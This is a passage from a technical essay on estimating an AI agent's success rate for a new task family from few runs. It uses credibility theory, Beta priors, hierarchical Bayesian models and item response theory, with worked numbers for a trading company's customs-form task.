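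If an agent succeeds on a fraction x of its n runs in a task family, the estimated variance of one run is x(1 − x) × n/(n − 1). The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for estimating x from the same runs. Dividing this variance by n gives the sampling variance of x.

B takes one more step. The five success rates have a variance of 0.00533 (the squared distances from 0.896, added up and divided by four). This is too large, because the rates would differ somewhat by luck even if the agent were equally good at everything. The company therefore subtracts the average sampling noise:

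B = 0.00533 − 0.00112 = 0.00421.

About a fifth of the apparent spread was noise. The remaining calculations are short:

K = 0.0900 / 0.00421 ≈ 21.4

Z = 12 / (12 + 21.4) ≈ 0.36

estimate = 0.359 × 100% + 0.641 × 89.6% ≈ 93.3%.

So the estimated success rate on customs forms is 93.3%. The movement from the raw 100% towards the pool mean is called shrinkage. In families like these, a rate based on 12 runs alone would typically be wrong by 8.7 percentage points and the pool mean by 6.5, while the combination would typically be wrong by 5.2. (These are root-mean-square errors, and they take μ, W and B as known.)

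The same K gives a weight for any number of runs.

| Runs on the new family | Z | Estimate if all succeed | Estimate if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 12 | 0.36 | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| 50 | 0.70 | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 0.90 | 99.0% | 98.5% |

One failure among the 12 forms would have cost three percentage points. After 200 runs, it would cost less than half a point.

The estimates for the established families also shrink toward the pool average, each by an amount that depends on that family's number of runs. Invoice matching has a weight of 0.90 and moves from 95% to 94.5%. Contract extraction has a weight of 0.74 and moves from 80% to 82.5%. Customs forms had the best raw record of the six families, but after shrinkage they rank third, behind address changes (97.0%) and invoice matching (94.5%).

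Bühlmann's 1967 paper gives no method for estimating W and B from data, and Bühlmann remarks that nobody had yet worked on the problem. The standard textbook method is now to subtract the noise from the spread. Dean's *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook chapter, gives a version that puts more weight on families with more runs. For the company, this version gives a K of about 18 and, with the pool mean Dean recommends, an estimate of 94.0%.

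The recommended mean weights each family's success rate by its Z and comes to 90.0%, close to the plain average of 89.6%. Weighting by number of runs gives the merged success rate of 92.0%, which would raise the customs estimate to 94.9%. The merged rate is the wrong choice here because customs forms are a new draw from the population of families, not from the population of runs.

### The same answer from a Beta distribution

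For success-or-failure data, Bühlmann's formula gives exactly the same estimate as updating a Beta distribution. Suppose the true rates of the families follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is μ = a/(a + b), and its variance is

B = μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + 1).

The average of θ(1 − θ) is μ(1 − μ) − B, which simplifies to B × (a + b). Dividing by B gives the credibility constant, K = a + b, which is the total count in the prior, or the number of runs the prior counts as. After s successes in n runs, the updated distribution has mean (a + s)/(a + b + n), which equals Z × s/n + (1 − Z) × μ.

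The company's pool therefore counts as 21.4 imaginary runs on customs forms, of which 89.6% succeeded. This is equivalent to a Beta(19.2, 2.2) prior. Adding the 12 real successes gives Beta(31.2, 2.2), whose mean is again 93.3%. Unlike Beta(1, 1), this prior reflects how the agent has done on the company's other work.

The Beta distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which Bühlmann's formula on its own does not. Beta(31.2, 2.2), which combines the pool with the agent's 12 customs forms, puts 5% of its probability below a success rate of about 85%. This lower bound is higher than either source gives alone. The corresponding bound is about 77% from the pool alone, and 79% from the 12 forms if we ignore the pool and start from Beta(1, 1).

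A company can calculate the probability that the true success rate exceeds a given threshold. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does this for language models by taking one minus the Beta distribution's cumulative probability at the threshold. For customs forms, there is about an 81% chance that the true success rate is above 90%, and a 42% chance that it is above 95%.

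The usual error bars rely on a normal approximation, justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), and are no use for a record this short. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them below a few hundred data points. With 12 successes out of 12, the standard formula √(x(1 − x)/n) gives a margin of error of zero.

The distribution can also predict a run of future results. If all customs forms share one success rate, the agent has about a 54% chance of getting the next ten right, whereas its raw record of 100% would imply certainty. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested predictions of this kind on models that had answered mathematics and science questions 80 times each. They fitted a shared distribution of success rates, built from one or more Beta distributions, to only five attempts per question. They then used it to predict results over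 60 attempts, including the chance that all 60 would succeed. On a science benchmark with 3,600 questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, against 13.7 for predictions from each question's raw rate. On two collections of competition mathematics, with 30 to 53 questions per test, the average errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, against 12.9 and 14.8 for the raw rates.

On the mathematics questions, the advantage disappeared when there were enough attempts to measure the result directly, and raw rates then did slightly better. The pool should likewise matter less for the company as customs forms accumulate, and the formula already accounts for this by raising Z.

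### When a straight line is the wrong shape

Bühlmann's derivation needs no assumption about how success rates are distributed across families, but it restricts the estimate to a linear function of the record. If the rates follow a Beta distribution, this restriction doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best possible estimate is linear anyway. The estimate can be much less accurate than the best possible one if the families' rates fall into separate clusters.

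Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on four-fifths of all task families and 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those need a tool it uses badly. The mean is 82%, B is 0.0676, W is 0.08 and K is only about 1.2. After 12 successes out of 12, the formula gives an estimate of 98.4%, although no family has a rate above 95%. The right answer is 95%, since the agent would almost never complete 12 in a row in a family where its rate is 30%. To allow for such clumps, Tironi and colleagues let their program combine up to four Beta distributions, but with five attempts per question, one was enough for every model on the science benchmark. Five families are too few to show whether the company's agent has clumps, so the company has to judge from what it knows about the tasks.

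### When the family is unlike the pool

The formula minimises the average error over all families, so it can still do worse than the raw rate on a particular one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, work out when this happens. They study a system that keeps a success record for each of an agent's reusable skills and decides from it which skills to rewrite. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the updated mean has a smaller expected squared error than the raw rate only if

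θ(1 − θ) ≥ n / (8n + 4).

At 12 runs the right-hand side is 0.12, so the raw rate is the better estimate whenever the true success rate is above 86% or below 14%. Beta(1, 1) does worse in these ranges because it pulls estimates towards 50%.

The company's own prior pulls the estimate towards 89.6%. By the same comparison of squared errors, this estimate is better than the raw rate if the agent's true rate on customs forms is between about 70% and 97%. An agent with a true rate of 99% would look a little worse than it is, so the company would do some unnecessary review. The error is more serious below 70%. If the agent got half of all customs forms wrong, the credibility estimate after 12 runs would average about 75%. A perfect record makes such a low rate very unlikely, but the company will use the same formula for other new task families whose first results are mixed.

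Wu and colleagues also tested both kinds of estimate on 40 financial tasks. In their own scaffold, the system solved 28 tasks with each of two models when it used Beta estimates, but only 15 and 18 when it used raw rates. Many of the raw-rate runs ended before producing a valid answer. In another scaffold, the difference was small, with 21 and 26 tasks solved using Beta estimates and 21 and 23 using raw rates. This is weak evidence that shrinkage leads to better decisions, and the benefit seems to depend on the rest of the system.

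The formula also assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes their success rates. Van Rijn and colleagues used Bühlmann–Straub credibility to stabilize their figures before grouping them. They state the equivalent condition that the groups' underlying risks are independent draws from one distribution.

The trading company has at least two reasons to doubt it. First, filling in customs forms begins with reading documents, as does contract extraction, the agent's weakest family. If the company used that family's 80% as the pool mean and kept K the same, the estimate would be 87.2%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) adds a measure of similarity to the Bühlmann–Straub approach for this sort of reason. Second, companies tend to stop giving an agent the work it does badly.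 If the trading company had dropped a family or two after poor results, the remaining five would make the agent look better at unfamiliar work than it is.

### When the rate moves or the runs overlap

The credibility formula assumes that an agent's success rate is the same for every run in its record. Bühlmann calls this homogeneity in time and contrasts it with homogeneity across the group, which credibility theory was designed to do without. He thought changes over time, especially steady trends, deserved more study. If a model update changes the agent's rate, K doesn't show the change, and the formula gives runs from the older version the same weight as newer ones.

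The runs also have to be independent. If the 12 successes included repeated attempts at the same forms and gave only as much evidence as four independent runs, Z would be 0.16 and the estimate would be 91.2%.

### How much depends on K

K is the least certain number in the calculation because the company estimated B from only five success rates. The table below shows how the customs estimate changes if K is halved or doubled.

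| K | Z at 12 runs | Estimate | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 0.53 | 95.1% | 86% |
| 21.4 | 0.36 | 93.3% | 85% |
| 42.8 | 0.22 | 91.9% | 85% |

The estimate moves by less than two percentage points either way, and the lower bound hardly moves. A smaller K raises the estimate by giving the perfect record more weight, but it also increases the uncertainty around the estimate because the prior counts as fewer runs. For this record, the two effects nearly cancel at the lower bound, so a decision based on the bound is less sensitive to K than one based on the estimate.

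This won't hold for every record. The estimate lies between the family's own rate and the pool mean, so K matters most when the two are far apart. If the agent had failed on 4 of the 12 forms, the same range of K would give estimates from 77% to 85%.

Halving and doubling K also understates how uncertain it is. If true rates were roughly normally distributed, a 90% interval for the variance behind five observed rates would run from about 0.4 to 5.6 times the observed variance. After the company subtracts the sampling noise, K could be from about 3 to 80, and the customs estimate from 91% to 98%. Removing one family can also have a large effect. Without address changes, the pool mean falls to 87.5%, K rises to 38 and the estimate drops to 90.5%.

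With so few families, the subtraction can produce a negative B when the sampling noise is larger than the observed spread. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* warns that the method gives no usable K in that case. A negative result from five families may only mean that their records are too short to show the differences, so it is not enough reason to set B to zero and merge everything.

Actuaries sometimes set K by judgement, choosing a small value to make the estimate respond quickly to new results or a large one to keep it stable. The company could do the same, or use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which includes the uncertainty about K in the estimate. Results from five more task families would narrow the range for K, because B measures how much families differ and each new family adds an observation.

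## Estimating all families together: hierarchical Bayesian models

The company's estimate of 93.3% for customs forms depends on a single value of K, although the data from its five established families are compatible with values from about 3 to 80. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates every family's success rate, the average across families and the spread between them together, instead of fixing K, so the uncertainty in each rate includes uncertainty about the spread.

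### The model, line by line

As before, θ is a family's true success rate and n its number of runs. The sign ~ means "is drawn from".

successes ~ Binomial(n, θ)

log-odds of θ ~ Normal(m, s)

m ~ any value, all equally plausible

s ~ HalfNormal(1)

The first line treats each run in a family as an independent trial with probability θ of success, as earlier calculations did.

The second line models the families as exchangeable draws from one distribution. The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the odds, θ/(1 − θ). A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, 90% has 2.20 and 98% has 3.89. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a normal distribution can describe them without implying success rates below 0% or above 100%.

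In that distribution, m is the log-odds of success for a typical family and s is the standard deviation, or spread. If m is 2.2 and s is 0.5, about two-thirds of families have success rates between 85% and 94%. If s is 1, the range is 77% to 96%, and if s is 2, it is 55% to 99%.

The last two lines are the priors on m and s. A half-normal distribution is the right-hand half of a normal distribution centred on zero, so small spreads are the most plausible and very large ones are unlikely. With a scale of 1, it gives a 95% chance that s is below 1.96.

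The Stan tutorial that analyses the baseball data fits both this log-odds version and one in which the rates follow a Beta distribution, as in the credibility calculation. The log-odds version is easier to extend because a company can add terms for other things that affect success.

### How software fits it

Fitting the model means finding which combinations of m, s and the six success rates are plausible given the company's 602 runs. Each combination's score is its plausibility under the priors multiplied by the probability of the observed results if that combination were true. A combination with a customs rate of 60% scores badly because 12 successes in a row would then be very unlikely. One with a customs rate of 95% and a tiny spread also scores badly, because contract extraction would then have to be close to 95% too.

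There are too many combinations to score them all, so the software takes a random walk among them. In the simplest version, it proposes a small change to the current combination at each step, always accepting the change if the score rises and sometimes accepting it if the score falls. After thousands of steps, it has visited each region roughly in proportion to the region's score. The estimate is the average of the customs rates it visited, and the lower bound is the rate that 5% of the visits fall below.

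A walk can get stuck, so *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) runs four separate walks and discards the first 2,000 steps of each. It then uses a statistic called R-hat, which should be close to 1, to check that the four agree. These checks catch faulty fitting, but a badly chosen model can still pass them.

### What the model adds to a fixed K

With the priors above, the spread s for the company's families is probably between about 0.4 and 1.7.

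This uncertainty matters most for a family with no runs. The software forecasts its success rate by drawing a new family from the distribution defined by each pair of m and s it visited. The average forecast is about 88%, close to the pool mean of 89.6%, but the 5% lower bound is about 64%, compared with 77% for the pool with a fixed K. The fixed version treated the mean and spread of the families as known, although the company had estimated both from five numbers.

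A hierarchical model can also have more levels. Luettgau and colleagues nest subdomains, such as a single coding benchmark, within domains, such as coding, and nest domains within AI models. The company could put individual customs forms below the family, so that three attempts at one form don't count as three forms. Milletarì and Kundu similarly separate luck on one task from differences in difficulty between tasks. The company could also add a level for the agent's version, with each version shifting the log-odds by some amount. Runs from before an update would then still count toward the estimate, but with less weight.

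However, the company has to estimate a separate spread for each level from the groups at that level. If its agent has had only two versions, the estimated spread between versions is little more than a guess.

Estimating the shared mean can also add error. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, compare a model that estimates the groups' common mean from the data with one that fixes it in advance. For normally distributed data, estimating the mean gives smaller errors on average unless the groups' true values are almost uncorrelated. A correlation slightly above zero is enough when there are many groups, but with five groups their formula requires more than 0.2. The company's five families meet any reasonable version of this condition, since their success rates are all far above the 50% that an uninformed person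 might have fixed in advance.

### The prior on the spread

When there are many groups, the prior on s hardly matters. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) covers at least 100 sites, enough for the data to determine the spread, so its half-normal prior mainly helps the software run smoothly. The blog post *3 new priors you can’t do without* says that "If you have enough groups you can get away with just about anything", but adds that in practice there won't be enough groups, and recommends an informative prior.

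Five families is not enough. The table shows how the company's results change with the scale of the half-normal prior. (The calculation approximates the record of each established family by a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, so the figures are rounded.)

| Scale of the prior on s | Customs forms: estimate | Customs forms: 5% lower bound | Family with no runs: 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
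| 0.5 | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| 1 | 94% | 86% | 64% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 55% |

As with K, the customs results barely change, because the agent's perfect record on customs forms offsets the wider spread. An untried family has no such record, so its lower bound falls by 19 percentage points. The choice of prior therefore matters much more when the company plans for work the agent has never done than when it judges customs forms.

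Medical statisticians, who often combine only a handful of trials, have the same difficulty. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) says that with few trials the data can't determine the spread well, so the prior has to cover all the plausible values. Gelman (2006) shows in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that the inverse-gamma family, a popular choice of supposedly noninformative prior, can cause serious problems. He recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation in general and a half-t prior when there are few groups. The half-normal is a limiting case of the half-t.

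For the scale, *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) uses 0.5 for typical medical comparisons and 1 if very large differences are possible. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) also describes 0.5 as reasonable. That figure applies to differences in how well a treatment works from one trial to another, and there is no reason an agent's success on invoices and contracts should vary by a similar amount. The company's five families fit best with a spread of about 0.85, which would be large for a set of medical trials, so a scale of 1 is a better starting point.

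A prior that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. Luettgau and colleagues use a scale of 0.1 for the spread between domains in one of their examples. They have over a thousand answers in each domain, enough to outweigh the prior, so their estimates are close to the raw rates. With the company's data, the same prior would make the estimates for the families nearly identical. The estimate for customs forms would be about 90%, and the estimate for contract extraction would rise from 80% to about 89%, although the agent failed on 12 of 60 contracts.

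### Reporting a range of answers

A company that can't defend one prior can choose several and report the range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this with a set of priors in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, and call the resulting range an envelope. Their model assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. They warn that it doesn't suit agents whose memory or tool use makes one task's outcome depend on another's, so a customs agent that keeps notes from form to form would need a different model.

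Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply the method to a system that reads chemical safety pages and lists the official hazard statements. They tested three language models on nine substances, ten times each. Two of the substances had a single hazard statement, and no model failed in its 18 to 20 runs on those two. The envelope for GPT-5-mini's failure rate on such substances still extended from 0.1% to 7.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that also never failed on the two substances, the upper end was 13.7%. The difference comes from the other seven substances, on which GPT-5-mini never failed and Qwen failed in 30 of 70 runs. Partial pooling should work this way, since a short record without failures deserves less trust when the same model does badly on similar work.

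An envelope spans the average estimates under the different priors, so it shows how much the priors disagree but leaves out chance variation in the sample. Tunctürk and colleagues say it is not a credible interval, the Bayesian range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Twenty runs without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 14% if they were independent, nearly twice the top of GPT-5-mini's envelope. But these runs weren't independent, because they covered only two substances. Treating repeats as separate evidence affected the results far more than the choice of prior did. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini's envelope for the whole workload widened from 0.05–3.6% to 0.4–33.5%.

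The width of an envelope also depends on which priors are in the set. Tunctürk and colleagues' default set includes a prior under which the average success rate is only about 8%. Nobody would expect a working agent to do that badly, so including this prior widens the envelope without reflecting anyone's real doubt. The company should include only priors that someone there would defend, and should choose them before looking at the results. It should report the estimate and the lower bound for each prior, as in the table above. If the decision is the same in every row, the company doesn't need to settle which prior is right.

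### Evidence from AI evaluation

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built HiBayES, software that fits hierarchical models to test results. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated its success rates at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Merging all the answers would give about 78% overall because there were more reasoning questions, the same distortion that the company's 200 invoice runs cause in its merged rate. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the rates for the two domains.

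The most relevant example from Luettgau and colleagues uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants that can use tools. Four AI models made about ten attempts at each task, with some models running at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that ignores differences between tasks can't describe this pattern, so the team gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared Beta distribution. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page, the model with separate success rates fitted the data better. If customs forms behave like GAIA tasks, repeated attempts at one form will add little evidence.

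One of their rules is that two models perform equally well if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This would mislead the company, because a short record produces a wide interval, which will contain many narrower ones. With K at 21.4, the interval for customs forms runs from about 83% to 99% and the one for invoice matching from about 91% to 97%. Under this rule, the company would conclude that the agent is equally good at both, even though it can't yet tell whether the agent is better at one of them.

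*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. These are the ordinary confidence interval, an item-level bootstrap that resamples single items, and a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups, as METR does with its task families. The methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates of performance, which could make two models look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

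That stability is a good reason to prefer a hierarchical model when data are scarce, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. An estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. The comparison also concerns the effect of a setting across many tasks, whereas the company wants the success rate of one particular family, for which shrinkage is riskier.

### When a smoothed rate loses to a raw one

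Wu and colleagues derive their condition for when smoothing helps by splitting the error into variance and bias, and the same derivation works for any Beta prior. Suppose the prior is Beta(a, b), with A = a + b, and the agent attempts n tasks with a true success rate of θ. The raw rate is right on average, so its mean squared error is just its variance:

raw error = θ(1 − θ) / n.

The smoothed rate is (a + successes)/(A + n). Its larger denominator reduces the effect of luck, but it is off-centre by (a − Aθ)/(A + n) on average. Its mean squared error is therefore

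smoothed error = [nθ(1 − θ) + (a − Aθ)²] / (A + n)².

The first term in the brackets comes from luck, and the second from bias. For the company, a is 19.2, A is 21.4 and n is 12. If the agent's true success rate on customs forms is 92%, the raw rate is typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points and the smoothed rate by 3.2. If the true rate is 55%, the raw rate is typically wrong by 14.4 points and the smoothed rate by 22.8. Luck alone would make the smoothed rate wrong by only about 5 points, so most of the 22.8 comes from bias towards the pool.

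Wu and colleagues also prove that, given the data, the smoothed estimate has a smaller expected error than any other, including the raw rate. The expected error is an average over the success rates that the prior and the data make plausible. The proof therefore assumes that the prior describes the families correctly, so anyone who suspects that customs forms are unlike the rest can't rely on it.

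### Right on average, wrong for one family

Bias affects intervals as well as estimates. The coverage of a 95% interval is how often it would contain the true value if someone repeated the exercise many times. If families are draws from the distribution the model assumes, the model's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average over families, but coverage for any one family can be much higher or lower.

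With the company's numbers, coverage varies widely between families. If the true success rate on a new family is 92%, the 95% interval after 12 runs (with K at 21.4) will almost always contain it. If the true rate is 55%, the interval will contain it only about 11% of the time, because it reaches down that far only when the agent succeeds on four or fewer of the 12 tasks. Families like the second should be rare if the pool is a fair guide, so average coverage can still be 95%. But anyone who runs such a family will usually get an interval that lies entirely above the true rate, which makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

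Government statisticians face this problem in small-area estimation, where they combine a few survey answers from one district with data from the rest of the country. Tam (2026), in *National Versus Domain*, simulated a labour survey modelled on Australia, with 13 regions and four scenarios. For national employment and unemployment, the 95% intervals contained the true figure in 87% to 97% of the simulated surveys. For regional unemployment, average coverage was between 56% and 94%, and in the worst region it was 2.5%. Few regions had coverage close to the average, because most were near 99% or near zero, depending on whether they resembled the country as a whole.

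Tam first tried a weaker prior, which changed coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points. Tam also tried the Prasad–Rao correction, which adjusts an interval's width for uncertainty about the spread. It raised average regional coverage for employment from 84% to nearly 100% in one scenario but lowered it from 77% to 52% in another. Tam concludes that changing the intervals' width does not reliably fix coverage because they are centred in the wrong place.

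Tam attributes the wrong centre to regions differing too little for the model to detect, which makes the model pull every region to the national average. This can't be the whole explanation, since coverage for unemployment was worst in the scenario that doubled the differences between regions. The company's families differ enough for the model to detect, and the estimate for customs forms gives about a third of its weight to their own record after only 12 runs. The company's problem should be milder than Tam's, but it would still affect a family far from the pooled average.

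*Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (Lei and Si, 2025) finds the same weakness in the binomial and log-odds model that the company would use. Lei and Si fixed the prior at a typical success rate of 50% and a spread of 1, and calculated the coverage of 95% intervals for every possible true rate. Coverage reached 95% only for true rates between roughly 25% and 75%, and it was worst near 0 and 100%. Averaged over all true rates, it was 81% with 5 observations and 88% with 50. An agent that a company wants to trust should have a success rate near 100%, so a prior centred on 50% is a particularly bad choice for it.

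Their remedy is an interval called "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A FAB interval keeps the total at 5% for every possible true rate but divides it unevenly between the two sides. The hierarchical model determines the split, which is chosen to make intervals short when the true rate is near the model's prediction. If the model is wrong, the interval becomes longer but its coverage should hold. This guarantee is exact for normally distributed data but only approximate for success rates, because successes come in whole numbers and rates can't go below 0 or above 100%.

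Lei and Si tested the method on simulated COVID-19 infection rates for 30 postal areas. They recommend a version based on the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that still works when every result is the same. This version's median coverage was above 95%, but its intervals were on average about 1.75 times as wide as the hierarchical model's. Its coverage was still below 95% in two areas where the observed rates were unusually high.

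The two kinds of interval differ most for a short record without failures. One county in the real data had 40 tests, all negative. The hierarchical model's interval for its infection rate was 0.6% to 1.6%. The recommended FAB interval was 0 to 8.8%, almost the same as an ordinary Wilson interval, which uses no other county's data. For the company's 12 customs forms, the Wilson interval is 76% to 100%, and the interval from the forms and the pool together is 83% to 99%. The company can use the narrower interval to plan across many families, where overestimates and underestimates average out. If a mistake about customs forms would be expensive, it should also look at the wider interval, which depends only on the forms.

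## Borrowing more from tasks that are more alike

The hierarchical model treats the company's task families as exchangeable, so a good record on address changes raises the forecast for customs forms about as much as a good record on contract extraction would. But the contract record should count for more, because customs forms and contracts both require the agent to read documents correctly. To change an address, the agent finds a customer's record and replaces one line.

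Using only contract extraction as the pool, which gave 87.2%, would discard the data from the other four families. A less drastic method is to predict success from features of the tasks. Another is to keep the families and model the success rates of similar ones as correlated.

### Ability minus difficulty

The first method starts from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and

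log-odds of success = ability − difficulty.

Here, the agent is the test-taker and each task is a question. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 succeeds 88% of the time.

On this scale the company's agent scores 1.39 on contract extraction and 3.89 on address changes, so contract extraction is harder by 2.5. Under the theory, an upgrade that raised the agent's ability by 1 would take contract extraction from 80% to 92% and address changes from 98% to 99%. But one agent's record only shows the difference between ability and difficulty. Separating the two requires results from several agents on the same tasks.

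The simple theory also can't say anything about a task that no agent has tried, because it estimates each difficulty from results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, get around this for coding agents by predicting difficulty from a description of the task. They first fit abilities and difficulties to published results in the usual way. They then fit a linear formula,

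difficulty ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b,

where each f is a feature of the task and each w is a weight. A penalty on large weights keeps the formula from fitting noise.

They tried two kinds of feature. One is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from the text of the task and its reference solution. The other is a set of 15 ratings by language models, mostly on scales of 1 to 5. Ten cover the problem statement, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs, how unusual it is and how hard the result is to check. The other five cover the tests, the reference solution and the surrounding code.

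They also split an agent's ability into two parts:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty.

Public leaderboards seldom test the same agent, but they often share a model or a scaffold, so the split lets Ge and colleagues combine results from several leaderboards. They can also predict how a known model will perform in a known scaffold when nobody has tried the two together. The method can't handle a model or scaffold with no results, so it wouldn't work for a scaffold the trading company had built itself.

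### Four tests on results the model had not seen

Ge and colleagues used four coding benchmarks and held back a different part of the results in each test. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a failed run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

On randomly held-out results, splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part lowered AUC by at most 0.005 compared with giving each agent its own ability. For agents held out entirely, whose model and scaffold each appeared in other agents, the split gave an AUC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predicting from each task's average success rate gave 0.85 and 0.84.

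The other two tests are closer to the company's problem because they hold back tasks. The table gives the results for the 15 ratings. For every task, the baseline uses the agent's average success rate (or its model's, for a new benchmark). The last column comes from a model that had seen the held-out results, so it is a ceiling.

| Held-out results | Baseline | Task ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
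| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The ratings help in every row, but on a new benchmark they close less than half of the gap to the ceiling. Ge and colleagues call the predictions for a new benchmark a coarse first estimate. A new task family is more like a new benchmark than a few more tasks from an old one, so the last two rows are the most relevant to the company.

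Some of the accuracy also depends on material that a deployer may not have. On GSO, where agents make programs faster, ratings based on the problem statement alone scored 0.71, no better than the baseline. Adding the code, the tests and the reference solution raised the score to 0.77. The company has some of this material, since the customs forms its clerks have filed for years can serve as reference solutions.

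Ge and colleagues also measured how much testing a good starting guess saves. For 30 agents, each combining a model with a scaffold, they predicted ability from those two parts before the agent had attempted any tasks. Without that prediction, it took about 10 randomly chosen tasks to get an equally accurate estimate. After about 40 tasks, the starting guess made little difference. The influence of the company's pool, which counts as 21.4 runs, fades at a similar pace.

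The theory assumes that one number can describe an agent's ability on every kind of task. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It tested eleven agents on finding and repairing security flaws in software, and the four best scored between 64% and 67% overall. If one number were enough, the same agent should lead on every type of flaw, apart from luck. Instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led outright on three of the ten types, Gemini 4 Argon on two and Muse Wonder on one, with a tie on the last. Luck explains part of this, because each type had only 17 to 40 tasks, and a success rate on 25 such tasks has a standard error of roughly 8 points. Even so, the company should be careful about using other agents' results to estimate how difficult tasks are, because what is hard for them may be easy for its own agent.

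### A good ranking can come with wrong percentages

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a program gives a 99% chance of success to every customs form that the agent later gets right, and 95% to every form that it gets wrong. Its AUC is a perfect 1, yet every form marked 95% fails. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (2026), a review of software that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, points out that AUC describes how well a program separates patients but does not show whether its probabilities are reliable.

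Some decisions only require ranking tasks by their chance of success. If the company has time to check 20 forms a day, it can check the 20 with the lowest predicted chances. But a rule that lets the agent file any form with a predicted chance above 95% requires the predictions to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the tasks given a 95% chance succeed.

Ge and colleagues' baseline also scores higher across agents, at 0.57 to 0.73, than the 0.5 it would score for a single agent. It gives each agent the same chance of success on every task, so its scores come entirely from separating strong agents from weak ones.

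### Rating the demands of a task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for one model at a time. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a task, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with descriptions and examples for each level. The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these scales. In the version published in *Nature* (2026), they report that five people's ratings agreed well with each other (0.83 on average, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) and that GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the people's consensus (0.86 on average).

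Demand ratings can explain why success rates differ among tasks that seem to be of one kind. One small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 90.5% of questions correctly on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. A typical question on the first benchmark rates about 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, while typical ratings on the second are around 4, and sometimes 5. If a deployer put both benchmarks in a single "mathematics" family, the family's overall success rate would not be useful.

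To turn ratings into predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and outputs a chance of success. They compared it with a forest that used embeddings of the question's text, and with a language model they trained to predict success from the question. The table shows averages over 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted chances and actual success rates, in percentage points.

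| Questions | Demand ratings: AUC / error | Text embeddings: AUC / error | Trained language model: AUC / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 1.1 | 0.81 / 3.2 | 0.84 / 4.3 |
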